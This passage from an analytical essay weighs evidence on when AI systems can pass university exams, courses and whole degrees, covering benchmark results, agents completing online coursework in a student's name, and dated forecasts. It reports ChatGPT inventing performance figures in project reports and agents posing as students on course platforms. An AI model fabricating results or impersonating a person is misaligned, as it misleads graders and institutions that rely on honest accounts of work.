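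They also suggested that it fits a plateau on other legal benchmarks. That may be right, but letter grades are a poor way to detect further progress at this level, because a model gets an A+ whether its script is the best in the class or far better than that. GPT-5.5 had room to improve on six of its eight exams, so the grade ceiling is only part of the explanation. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that AI could earn a top law grade in some subjects by 2025, but still not in every subject in spring 2026.

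Some recent papers make progress look slower than it is because they test old models, so for a forecast, a model's release date matters more than the paper's date. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, published in April 2026, concludes that accuracy is "still not sufficient for reliable academic evaluation". The models it discusses include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024. The conclusion may be right about them, but it provides little evidence about the models students could use when the paper appeared.

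### Irrelevant information

A test with unpublished economics problems suggests that high marks can be fragile. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer, and kept them private so that no model could train on them. The test is closer to a benchmark than to the "graduate economics exam" in the paper's title, because no real students or examiners took part.

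Every problem had a clean version and a version with a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. An invented example is a question that gives a shopper's income and preferences and the prices of two goods, then adds that the shop's rent has gone up. The rent doesn't change what the shopper should buy at those prices.

Akimitsu asked for each version with and without an explanation, and had 38 models answer all four forms five times. Another model, Grok 4.3, compared the answers with the key. These are the average shares of correct final answers:

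| | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|
| Clean problem | 55.2% | 62.2% |
| With a red herring | 43.6% | 49.1% |

The red herring lowered scores by about 12 points on average. It hurt 37 of the 38 models, and the worst affected lost 27 points. Asking for an explanation raised scores, as it had for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions at EPFL, but it didn't help the models ignore the distraction. The models also tended to rate the problems with red herrings as easier than the clean ones, so a student who used those ratings to decide which answers to check would check the wrong ones.

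The red herring hurt models that reason by default as much as it hurt models that can't reason at all. This is the most surprising result, because extra thinking time should help a model check which facts matter. However, Akimitsu ran every model in its default mode, and some of the models can reason but do so only when the user asks. The Maryland professors used the highest setting available. Akimitsu's experiment shows what a user gets without changing the settings, and a student who changed them might do much better.

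The average across 38 models is also the wrong number for most forecasts, which depend on whether at least one system passes. The best model got 83.4% of the clean problems right, the median model 58.1% and the weakest 27.4%. Tests of "AI" on the same exam in 2026 could therefore produce a good grade or a clear fail, depending on the model.

There are two reasons to be careful with the exact scores. First, one problem had a success rate of 0.3%, which could mean that it was very hard or that the answer key was wrong, as in MMLU's virology questions. A second AI marker agreed with Grok on 97.6% of a sample, but both used the same key, so their agreement can't rule out a mistake in it. Second, neither marker gave partial credit, which made up most of the marks in Kaiserslautern.

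### What MIT's committee said

The committee on AI and teaching that MIT set up in January 2026 made the broadest claim of this period. It reported in August that AI can already give credible solutions and reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, mathematics and science problems, proofs and coding (MIT, 2026). Taken literally, this is close to saying that AI can do the written work of every undergraduate programme at MIT.

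The committee offered this as a judgement and published no graded test to support it, nor had it been asked to. *AI and education* (Kornbluth, 2026), a letter from MIT's leaders that the university's president released with the report, lists the committee's three tasks: assessing how people at MIT use AI, finding new ways of teaching and assessing, and proposing a policy. The committee held listening sessions and drew on surveys of students' habits and attitudes, but neither can show what mark an AI system would get in a given course.

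The claim is still an informed judgement. The 18 members included professors of mathematics, physics and computer science, and they heard from instructors who read AI-assisted homework every week. The results from Tokyo and Kaiserslautern also make the claim plausible for mathematics and engineering exams.

But "credible" is a lower standard than "correct". ChatGPT's project reports in Illinois looked credible and included exact performance figures, but ChatGPT had invented the figures. The MIT report is also inconsistent about how much coursework AI can do. Earlier, it says only that AI can already do "many" of the problems and assignments in MIT classes. AI could do most of a course's assignments and still fail one badly, and the report doesn't give a pass mark in either place.

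Models have improved a great deal since the withdrawn 2023 paper on MIT's curriculum, so the committee's claim is much more likely to be right than the paper's was. Even so, a question about whether AI has passed the written work of an MIT degree should not resolve as "yes" because of one sentence in a policy document. Instructors could test the claim fairly easily by mixing AI answers into one term's homework and marking it all blind.

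The committee thought that learning goals involving labs, projects or performances "may not require much adjustment". That is a judgment about what students should learn, so it doesn't mean that AI would fail the projects. In the same report, the committee said that students with AI coding tools can now build nearly professional software in a single term. For software at least, a project is no longer much of an obstacle to a student who uses AI, although it may still stop an AI system working without human direction.

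### Model, format or rules

When an AI system loses marks, it helps to know whether a better model would have earned them. Some losses come from the test's format. Kortemeyer had to describe every graph in words because ChatGPT could not see it. By autumn 2024 this was a minor problem in the Illinois course, where homework and exam scores were only about one to two points lower from screenshots than from typed text. Drawing has improved less. In Kaiserslautern, o3 lost some points on plots, and a year later Claude could not draw the region that a Tokyo mathematics question asked for.

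Systems also lose marks because of rules about what they may see. With web search or a copy of the new Supreme Court decision, o3 would probably have earned a higher grade in administrative law. Whether that counts as help depends on what students may bring to the exam, and a student who had attended the lectures would already know the case.

Giving a model more course material does not always raise its score. In Illinois, short extracts from the relevant lectures raised scores by a few points. In Maryland, the professors gave o3 all 70,000 words of one colleague's class notes, and it did slightly worse than without them. That is a single exam, but it is consistent with the economics problems, where 37 irrelevant words were enough to lower performance. The models still seem to have trouble working out what matters. This should also make a whole course harder than its separate questions, because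 an enrolled system has to find the relevant page by itself among months of material.

The low project marks in Illinois probably have two causes. ChatGPT's poor design choices and weak justifications are failures of the model. Its made-up results may be due as much to the copy-and-paste rule as to the model, since an agent can run a simulation and read the output. ChatGPT lost 36% of the project points. Nobody has repeated the course with a 2026 agent, so it isn't clear how much of that loss would remain.

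Courses are also changing in ways that will make old and new results hard to compare. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a computer science course at the University of Washington Bothell whose instructor thinks AI tools can complete most of the assignments. In 2023, a midterm and a final made up 40% of the grade. The 2026 version has no exams, and a team project is worth 40%. Students may use AI for everything except their written reflections.

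MIT's committee instead suggests oral exams, portfolios, conversations about homework and some regular in-person activity in every course. A language model that could do all the written work well would still lose marks for missing the discussions. In Bothell, by contrast, a team could get most of its project marks for work that AI did with the instructor's permission. A forecast that AI will pass "an introductory computer science course" by 2028 therefore needs to name the course and the year of its syllabus.

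## 2025 to 2026: software agents inside online courses

When ChatGPT earned a B in control engineering at Illinois, Puthumanaillam and colleagues pasted in the questions, added lecture notes and submitted the answers. An agent can do these steps itself. Once a student has given it their login, it can open the course site, check what is due, read the material, take the quiz, post in the class discussion and hand in the essay.

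An online course's site usually runs on a learning management system such as Canvas, Blackboard or Brightspace, which holds the lectures, assignments, quizzes and grades. In an asynchronous course, which has recorded lectures and no live sessions, the instructor may never meet the students outside the site. When a software agent does the coursework, the university thinks the enrolled student is doing it and gives that student the credit.

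### What instructors have shown

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which an agent took a complete online course. Such a trial would not be hard to design. In 2023, researchers at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's exam answers under the names of fictitious students. Researchers could similarly give an agent an account in one course for a term, score anything it missed as zero and record every time a person stepped in.

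The next best evidence comes from instructors who tried agents on parts of online courses. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* lists several demonstrations. David Wiley, an open-education researcher, had OpenAI's agent log into Canvas, check the to-do list, take a quiz and write a short assignment. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, tested Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, web browsers with built-in agents, on quizzes and discussions. Tim Mousel showed that an agent could log in, find the assignments due and complete them.

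Josh Brake also had Comet do an assignment in his own Canvas course. Marc Watkins wrote in *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI* that this looked "pretty impressive", but he wasn't sure how effective Comet was at assignments in general.

These demonstrations are good evidence that agents could navigate a real course platform by late 2025, but poor evidence about the grades they would earn. Each covers only a few tasks, and anyone recording a demonstration can start again if it goes wrong.

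Agents also differ in how much human involvement they need. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, ChatGPT's agent stops for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet continues on its own once a user starts it. Forecasters who rule out human help would have to specify whether approving an operation counts as help.

### Einstein and a free statistics course

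Einstein, an agent from the company Companion, got the most attention. In February 2026, 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* reported the developers' claims that Einstein would attend lectures, write papers, and log into Canvas to take tests and join discussions.

Companion took Einstein down within days, on 26 February. It had first toned down its marketing, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026). Instead of promising to "knock out assignments" while students slept, it offered to prepare flashcards and study plans overnight. The company's chief executive, Advait Paliwal, said he had received a cease-and-desist order from the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name.

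Some observers doubted that Einstein had ever worked. Downes (2026) quotes Michelle Kassorla, who tried it and found within minutes that it was "just a wrapper" around OpenClaw, an agent program that anyone can install. He also quotes Watkins, who couldn't tell whether Einstein was a hoax, a failed launch or a kind of performance. In The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race*, Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, asked whether it was "even real", but thought that such a tool would exist within six months if it didn't already.

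Paliwal had given people reason to be suspicious by saying that he released Einstein to alert educators to how good AI was at schoolwork, and that he had asked an AI to design a website "that people would get angry over".

Both remarks appear in *Is Schoolwork Optional Now?* (The Atlantic, 2026), which describes the best test of Einstein, run by the journalist Lila Shroff. She enrolled in a free, self-paced introductory statistics course and had Einstein take it for her. It completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour with a perfect score, while Shroff barely read the course website.

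Einstein did complete a whole course at least once, but the course was much easier to pass than one that counts towards a degree. Einstein took one of the quizzes 15 times. If a quiz has four options per question and the site shows which answers were right after each attempt, a program that can't do statistics could keep its right answers, change the wrong ones and get a perfect score by the fourth attempt. Einstein needed many more attempts, so the site may have given less feedback, or the agent may have had trouble with the page. Either way, the perfect score is weak evidence of how much statistics it could do.

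Shroff's test also took place in a single sitting. It did not require the agent to come back every week, notice changed deadlines or keep track of what the instructor had said in earlier weeks, as a term-long university course would.

If Kassorla was right about the wrapper, Einstein was less original than its marketing suggested, and its abilities came from general-purpose software that was still available after Companion took its website down. David Hitchcock, a historian at Canterbury Christ Church University, told Times Higher Education that Einstein was "simply a distillation" of what ordinary chatbots and agents already offered students.

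### What The New York Times found

In August 2026 The New York Times published a report by Dana Goldstein and Alan Blinder on agents in online courses, which The Indian Express republished as *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*. The report explains that agents can watch lecture videos, take tests, write papers and chat with classmates, so students can outsource a semester of work. But it doesn't identify a course that an agent completed or a grade that one earned, so its evidence doesn't fully support the Indian Express headline.

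In the newspaper's own, narrower test, reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a paper on a student's behalf, and none refused. The companies had therefore not blocked an obvious request for help with cheating, but the test didn't establish whether the papers would have passed. It also didn't require an agent, since a chatbot can write a paper.

Most of the other evidence in the report is instructors' suspicions. Karen Costa, who has taught online for almost 20 years, noticed an "influx" of AI-generated work in 2025 and wondered whether she was just interacting with bots. Kathryn Kysar, a community college teacher, had students who did terribly on a first punctuation test and soon after handed in work full of correctly used semicolons. She said experienced teachers can usually recognise cheap AI writing within 30 seconds.

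The instructors are probably right that students are submitting a lot of AI-written work. But an essay looks the same whether a student or an agent pasted it into Canvas, so we can't tell from their accounts how common agents are. Kysar's figure of 30 seconds may also be optimistic. At Reading, markers missed nearly all of GPT-4's scripts, and teachers who recognise the clumsy cases can't count the ones they miss.

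The report is more informative about how many courses are exposed to software agents. More than half of American college students took at least one online class in the previous year, up from about a third in 2019. Many of those classes are asynchronous, and some students earn whole degrees online.

### Whether agents should identify themselves

An agent that uses a student's login looks like the student to the course platform. Blackboard's February 2026 position paper, *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy*, made this point and concluded that no platform could reliably detect agents on its own, let alone block them. *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), from the California Virtual Campus, which provides online community college courses, reported hearing the same from colleges that use Canvas. Instructure, which owns Canvas, told reporters that it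 "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents", as quoted in The Verge's *Ai agents cheating school students*.

Blackboard wants the companies that make agents to label them using a technical standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The developer uses a secret key to sign every request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. Blackboard would then show universities where agents had been active and let them decide what to allow.

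A valid signature proves that an agent is present, but an agent without one could still be mistaken for a person, so the scheme would only be useful if nearly all the major developers took part. Blackboard admits that the scheme would not solve the whole problem and also recommends changes to assessment. By August the company had bought an app that checks who is doing the work by learning how each student types.

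Instructors who have campaigned on the issue mostly want labels, blocks or both. In October 2025 the Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents teachers of languages and literature, called for universities to be able to block agents in course platforms. Mills, a member of the task force that drafted the statement, said in the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025) that she hoped public pressure would make AI companies stop their systems from completing assignments on those platforms. She accepts that students will find other ways to cheat, but objects to companies making it easy and cheap. She also told 404 Media that society could decide that "bots need to be labeled as bots", and that enforcing this would take continuing effort, as cybersecurity does.

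Perplexity opposes both measures. It told The New York Times that limiting agents in course platforms, or making them identify themselves, "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". The privacy argument has some merit. If a student uses an agent because of a disability, for example, a label could reveal this to the university. But the university already knows who has logged in, and the signature would only need to name the software.

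The security argument is harder to accept, because a label wouldn't add to the risk students already take when they use an agent like Einstein. They have to give it access to their university account. Damien Williams, who teaches philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina, told Times Higher Education that this was "extremely dangerous" because the same login often opens a student's email and financial aid records.

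Perplexity has also been inconsistent about cheating. In September 2025 it offered students its $200 Comet browser for free. A few weeks later its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, saw a student using Comet to cheat and replied, "Absolutely don't do this" (Roytburg, 2025, *Perplexity's 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI*). Watkins complained that the company was condemning behaviour its marketing encouraged.

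Google and OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's questions about agents that pose as students, but both said they were working with educators to protect learning. Outside education, Amazon has threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

### Has an agent passed a course?

There is no published case of an agent passing a whole credit-bearing course by itself and receiving a grade. In Illinois, ChatGPT's work added up to a B in a real course, but people operated the chatbot. The agent Einstein worked with almost no human involvement, but its course was free, carried no credit and had no instructor to mark the work.

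It is tempting to combine the two results and conclude that an agent would have earned the B. The agent might miss some of the work, though. Suppose it did everything as well as ChatGPT did in Illinois but failed to submit a random 10% of it. Its expected grade would be

$$0.9\times 82.24\approx 74\%$$

That is probably a C. It could miss about 15% and still average 70%. A course is fairly forgiving of small failures.

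Exams are a much bigger obstacle. They made up half the grade in the Illinois course, so ChatGPT's total would have been about 37% without any exam marks. An agent that cannot sit a supervised exam would fail that course however well it did the homework.

An agent could quite plausibly pass an asynchronous online course that has no supervised exams. Given what agents can do and how many online students have a reason to use them, one probably already has. This is an inference, however, and settling a forecast about passing a course should still require a documented case.

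There is even less evidence about degrees. Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students' online courses* raises the question of whether a student could complete an entire degree while learning very little, but gives no example. One is unlikely to exist yet, because a student who had an agent do all their coursework from September 2025, when Comet became free, would have finished about a quarter of a four-year degree by the following September.

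### Who saw it coming

In April 2024, Wiley's *An "AI Student Agent" Takes an Asynchronous Online Course* described software that would log into Canvas as the student, follow the calendar, join discussions, write assignments and take quizzes "without any intervention from the learner whatsoever". Wiley wasn't sure how likely it was that such software would exist by autumn 2024, but thought it "highly likely" by autumn 2025.

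Wiley argued that all the necessary parts already existed. GPT-4 could pass many exams, and other programs let a language model operate a keyboard and mouse. He thought two people could put the parts together in a weekend, and he had tried a toy version on his laptop. The main obstacle was price, since he estimated that using GPT-4 for one course would cost well over $100. He expected this obstacle to be temporary, and 17 months later students could use Comet for free.

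His forecast was right about the technology, since by autumn 2025 agents were doing the individual tasks he had listed. But he didn't say whether an agent had to finish a course, or with what grade. Shroff's test, the first clear report of an agent doing a whole course, appeared in April 2026 and involved no credit. If "highly likely" means 90%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.01 if agents only had to do the listed tasks, and 0.81 if it required a documented pass in a credit course by autumn 2025.

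The better-known forecasting exercises did not cover a human enrolling and a machine doing the work. The 2016 survey, Steinhardt's contest and Caplan's bet were about how well an AI system would do on a task or a test, and Goertzel's robot student would have enrolled as itself. The people who did consider this scenario were mostly teachers. They were worried about cheating and, apart from Wiley, rarely gave a date. Pimbblet and Morrell at Hull, for example, imagined a student attending the labs and leaving the rest to GPT-4.

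## 2023 to 2026: predicted dates for a full degree

Hardly anyone has published a year by which they expect an AI system to earn a degree. Goertzel set no deadline for his Robot College Student Test, and Wiley's dated forecast about agents covered only a single online course. The closest dated predictions come from people forecasting AI in general, who mentioned graduates or a degree to convey how capable it would be.

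Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prediction in August 2023 in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made another in his long essay *Situational Awareness*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included a third in *AI 2027*, a story about how AI might overtake people, told a few months at a time. Robbins's essay about Claude going to college has no date, but it is the only one of these sources that discusses a university conferring a degree.

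| Forecaster | Wording | Due | Nearest level of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | After an hour's talk, a model seems "basically like a generally well educated human" | August 2025 to August 2026 | None, though an oral exam is similar |
| Aschenbrenner | Machines "will outpace college graduates" | End of 2026 | Exam |
| Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues | AIs "can do everything taught by a CS degree" | End of 2026 | Written work of a programme |
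| Robbins | AI can already "earn the whole degree" | No date | Awarded degree |

### Amodei's hour of conversation

Patel asked when AI would reach "something kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold and chose a modest one, a model that would seem much like a well-educated person in a conversation of an hour or so. He thought this "could happen in two or three years" unless companies or governments slowed development for safety reasons. He added that such a model might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

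The three years ended in August 2026, and the forecast looks right. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Patel also found it "basically accurate". But it was easy to get right, because Amodei didn't say who would do the talking or what they would ask, and "could happen" is compatible with almost any result. The 2026 article words the prediction more firmly than he did, as "We should expect systems which". When Patel interviewed him again that year, Amodei said progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", which is a wide margin for a forecast that looked only two or three years ahead.

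The forecast also has little to do with finishing a degree. In the 2023 interview, Amodei pointed out that chatbots were designed to answer one question or a few, and had nothing like the past experience a person accumulates. An hour's conversation barely tests for that experience, which a student needs constantly in a fifteen-week course. The closest university equivalent to such a conversation is an oral exam, which most of the written tests left out. But an oral exam covers one subject, and someone with a good general education would fail one in plasma physics.

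### Aschenbrenner's college graduates

Aschenbrenner's sentence appears in two versions. In a PDF of the essay dated 6 June 2024, he writes that machines will outpace "college graduates" by 2025/26. The version quoted in AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) has "many college graduates". The extra word makes the forecast much easier to fulfil, because a system that beats only the weakest tenth of graduates has outpaced many graduates, though few readers would say it had outpaced graduates in general.

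Aschenbrenner made his prediction by comparing models to students. As AGI Friday retells it, GPT-2 in 2019 was at preschool level, GPT-3 in 2020 was at elementary-school level, and GPT-4 in 2023 was at the level of a smart high-schooler. Each step came with far more computing power and better methods, and he expected both to keep improving. If the pattern held, models would next reach the level of a graduate and then that of an expert with a PhD.

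School levels are a poor scale for this because models don't learn subjects in the order students do, as GPT-4's physics marks at Hull showed. A system can be at graduate level in one subject and fail another, and a judge can't tell from the word "outpace" which subject to count.

The people who have graded the forecast disagree mainly about its scope. AGI Friday's reviewer wrote in autumn 2025 that the forecast was "absolutely" true of homework and exams, but that Aschenbrenner had meant more than those. He was unsure whether a high exam score means as much for a language model as for a person, since developers train models on similar questions. He also noted that agents given tasks on the open internet still mostly failed.

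*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded the claim that AI would overtake graduates "on track" in mid-2026. It cited scores of about 83% for GPT-5.4 on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, and about 80% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. It gives no graduate's score on either benchmark, so readers can't tell whether the models outperform graduates, or by how much. The author also disclosed that Claude had helped gather the evidence and write the text, so the assessment was not fully independent of the AI being assessed.

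Aschenbrenner's forecast was right about exams in at least some subjects. In April 2025, early in the period he named, OpenAI's o3 beat all 90 students on a thermodynamics exam. Those students were only partway through a degree, however, and graduates are harder to test because they rarely sit exams in what they studied. Outside exams, people can still dispute the forecast after 2026 because he did not name a task or a way to measure it.

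### Everything in a computer science degree

The line in *AI 2027* comes from a section on late 2026 called "AI Takes Some Jobs". In the story, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AIs can do everything taught by a computer science (CS) degree. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were highly uncertain overall, but called their forecasts up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. They based those forecasts on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, so it is fair to judge this line more strictly than the later parts of the story.

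The prediction is probably close to true if it is read as a claim about coursework. GPT-4 failed an exam on real-time systems in Krefeld and some of the computer science courses in Lausanne. Newer models are far better at long calculations, and MIT's committee thought in August 2026 that AI could handle almost any written undergraduate assignment. But nobody has published a test of a 2026 model on a whole computer science programme. "Everything" is also a strict standard, since the claim would be false if the best model failed a single course.

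Some computer scientists would disagree about what the degree teaches. Azer Bestavros, who oversees computing and data science at Boston University, said that writing code "was never the reason why we taught programming languages". In Boston University's *AI Didn't Kill the Computing Degree*, he says the point is critical thinking and the ability to check someone else's work. This complicates the *AI 2027* line, which also describes people "making a killing" by managing and quality-controlling teams of AIs. If a degree teaches students to check work, and companies still pay people well to check it, then the AIs in the story can't quite do everything in the degree. However, those people may have learned to check work on the job.

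Traders on the play-money site Manifold have been betting on this *AI 2027* prediction since 2025. Their market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave it a 45% chance in October 2025 and a 48% chance on 7 March 2026. A probability that holds steady as the deadline approaches implies some good news along the way. If a "yes" were equally likely in any remaining month, the implied chance per month rose from about 4% to about 6.5%. The market is small, though, and a few trades could explain the change.

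The price also reflects the probability of a different event. When a trader asked how the line would resolve, the market's creator chose "established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer". AI could pass every course in a computer science degree and still be unable to do that job, because new graduates can't fully do it either until an employer has trained them. Someone could reasonably give the coursework claim 90% and the market 10%. A consensus also takes time to form, so the market could resolve "no" even if AI was capable enough in December.

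A similar Manifold market, *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, shows how such a question can go wrong. A "yes" required an AI to go through the full "just out of undergrad" coding loop of taking a task description, changing the code, writing tests, submitting the work and discussing it with managers. The creator resolved it as "no" on 6 January 2026, saying it still wasn't useful to give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a junior developer's worth of work and then just review the result.

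One trader objected that the criteria didn't mention usefulness, and that the typical new graduate isn't very good. Another had spent more than $200 trying and failing to get Claude to build a project that he thought any junior developer worth hiring could build easily. The first trader guessed that at most 80% of the 2019 graduates who became software engineers could have built it in 80 hours. The two had different graduates in mind, and the word "many" in Aschenbrenner's sentence leaves the same uncertainty about which graduates are meant.

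### The job market and the pace of the story

The *AI 2027* prediction of turmoil for junior engineers has held up fairly well. Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 19% from its peak in late 2022, according to ADP payroll data analysed by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Seldo blames AI in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, and points out that employment grew in every age group over 30.

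It is much less clear that AI's ability to complete a computer science degree caused the fall. The peak was in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new and couldn't pass an economics midterm, so the decline began before any AI system could do most of a degree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that some researchers think young workers' difficulties are largely unrelated to AI. It also cited a preliminary analysis by the research group Burning Glass, which found that prospects for young computer science graduates had clearly worsened but were still better than for most other majors. Burning Glass's Sigelman called the belief that these graduates are doomed "very much exaggerated". Because researchers were so divided in May, a consensus that AI can fully replace a junior engineer looks unlikely by the end of December.

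The story's authors have checked their own progress. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, about 20 months before the end of 2026. At 65% of the pace, 20 months of progress takes

$$\frac{20}{0.65}\approx 31\text{ months}$$

which would move the line about the computer science degree to late 2027. However, they also found most of their qualitative predictions on pace, and this is a qualitative one. If it turns out to be late, it will probably be by about a year, which is small for a forecast of this kind. The Todai team and the researchers surveyed in 2016 both missed by about three years, although they were looking much further ahead.

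### No market on an awarded degree

Metaculus and Manifold don't seem to have a forecasting question with clear criteria about an AI system earning a degree, though a small one may exist. The closest question on Metaculus, *When will the first major tech company offer a university course* (2024), is about when such a company will offer a course taught primarily by AI. Only 14 people had forecast it, with a median of April 2030 and a 45% chance of a date after January 2031.

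Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the prediction that an AI system will get a degree, because no group of forecasters has given a probability and a date under an agreed rule. Forecasts for the MATH benchmark, by contrast, could be checked in June 2022 and were too low by a known number of points. If a university graduates an AI system in 2031, people will disagree about whether it was predictable from 2023, and there will be no record of what experts expected to settle the disagreement.

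One reason for the gap may be that the outcome depends on a university's decision as well as on technology. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores, but they have no trend data on how willing registrars are to enrol AI systems. A degree also takes years, so a market on it is slow to resolve. A question about a programme's written work would be better, since a university could run the test in a single year and publish the marks.

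### The case for an early date

One argument for an early date is that most of the work in many subjects is written, in the form of exams, essays, problem sets and code. By 2026, the best models were getting good marks on most of these. A student can also choose a degree that avoids the parts that are difficult for AI, and Robbins suggests computer science, mathematics, statistics or theoretical physics.

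The length of a degree is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the work is divided into small pieces. A US degree takes about 5,400 hours of study, far longer than any AI system can work reliably on a single task. But those hours are spread over 40 three-credit courses, each taking about nine hours a week for 15 weeks. The control engineering course in Illinois had about 115 pieces of graded work, most of them single homework questions. Forty such courses would have about 4,600 pieces, averaging a little over an hour of study each.

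Kokotajlo and colleagues made the same argument about jobs. In their scenario, the best AI in early 2026 is bad at even simple tasks if they take a long time, such as beating an unfamiliar video game. It is still useful because people can usually split a day's work into smaller chunks and manage the AI like a "scatterbrained employee". University staff split coursework for students by publishing a list of assignments with instructions and deadlines.

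The tasks that AI can handle are also getting longer. Researchers measure this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a system completes half the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster wrote that by early March, her mid-January prediction for software tasks over the whole year already looked clearly too conservative.

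A time horizon doesn't translate directly into a grade. It is the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, whereas history markers give partial credit. Some university work is also hard to split into shorter tasks. A final-year thesis can take hundreds of hours, and a bad choice of question in the first month may not become obvious until the last.

When AI can complete a whole degree depends on how hard the last few courses are compared with the rest. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the *AI 2027* team, describes a model that deals with the same uncertainty about programming jobs. One setting controls whether AI masters coding tasks nearly "all at once", or does most of them early and needs far more capability for a long tail of hard ones. If university courses have a long tail, a system could pass 38 courses years before it passes all 40.

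### Forty courses at 95%

In the earlier calculation, a system with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 courses had a 13% chance of passing them all, or 90% with one resit per course. A resit rule therefore matters more than most improvements in the model would. To have an even chance of passing all 40, a system needs a 98.3% chance in each course without resits, or 87% per attempt with one resit allowed. Having fewer courses also helps. A US master's degree often takes about ten, and at 95% per course a system would pass them all 60% of the time without resits. The first degree that an AI system completes may well be a master's, so a forecaster should say whether a master's counts.

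These figures depend on independence, which is a bad assumption here. The same 95% can come from very different situations:

| Situation behind the 95% | All 40 passed, no resits | All 40 passed, one resit each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% chance of failing each course | 13% | 90% |
| Certain to pass 38 courses and certain to fail two | 0% | 0% |
| 95% chance of passing every course, 5% chance of failing every course | 95% | 95% |

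A text-only system would fall in the middle row if its degree had two compulsory lab courses. It would pass 95% of its courses but could never graduate, because it would fail the lab courses for the same reason at every resit. The bottom row describes a system with one general weakness or none. For example, an agent might lose track of deadlines after a few weeks, which would hurt its results in every course.

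Some failures are close to independent. GPT-4 gave opposite answers to one of Caplan's midterm questions in two separate runs, and a resit would help with that kind of error. But a model that doesn't know the Supreme Court has overruled a precedent will probably make the same mistake again, unless it can look the case up or its developer has updated it by then. Over a four-year degree, the developer would replace the model several times. This should help the system pass, but it makes it unclear whether the system that finishes the degree counts as the same one that started it.

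A better way to estimate the chance of a degree is to check first whether it has a compulsory part that the system cannot complete. If it does, the chance is zero until the university changes the rule or someone builds a different kind of system. Multiplying the chances of passing the remaining courses is useful only once no such part remains, with some allowance for weaknesses that affect several courses.

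The calculation also changes if the forecast is about any AI system rather than a particular one. Suppose 20 systems each have an independent 13% chance of passing all 40 courses. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-0.13)^{20}\approx 0.94$$

Different companies' models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a forecast that "an AI" will complete a degree is much more likely to be right than a forecast that a specific model, such as GPT-6 or Claude, will.

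Passing every course might not be enough either, because a university can also require a minimum average. ChatGPT barely passed Kortemeyer's physics course, and its grade was below the average required to graduate. But a university may also allow a failed course, and if a system could fail one of the 40 and still graduate, its chance of graduating without resits would rise from 13% to about 40%.

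### What a better language model would not fix

The case for a late date is mostly about requirements that have nothing to do with writing well. They differ in who could remove them:

| Requirement | Would a better language model be enough? | What else could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab work and placements | No | A capable robot, or a university that accepts simulated labs |
| Oral exam | Possibly, by video | Written questions instead |
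| Thesis | For the text, mostly | A supervisor and a committee willing to take part |
| Identity check | No | A university that agrees to register software under its own name |
| Admission | No | A programme without a selective application |

Labs are the clearest obstacle, as they were for GPT-4 at Hull. A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing a subject without labs, but general education requirements often include science. Robbins's solution, simulated lab work, would make a degree easier to get, but people would then argue about whether it was the same degree.

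Oral exams look less secure than they did at the time of the Hull study. A system that can pass for an educated person over an hour of conversation has much of what it needs to pass one. But it also has to defend its own choices, and if it had invented figures, as ChatGPT did in its project reports in Illinois, an examiner who asked about them would soon discover that they were made up.

A student writing a thesis needs an adviser, and a committee has to judge whether the result is original and significant. An openly artificial student would have to find academics willing to spend their time on it, which some might do out of curiosity. Robbins also notes that many academics try to judge the person behind the work, including effort and improvement. An AI system that hands in equally excellent work in weeks one and fifteen might puzzle a marker who was looking for progress.

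Admission is a smaller barrier than it seems. Selective universities require essays and evidence of character, but Robbins points out that many public ones use a simple checklist. CU Boulder's *MS in Artificial Intelligence on Coursera* requires no transcripts or application. Anyone who earns at least a B in each course of a three-course pathway gets in, even without a bachelor's degree, and graduates receive the same diploma as students on campus. AI systems do well on the kind of test that programmes like this use for admission.

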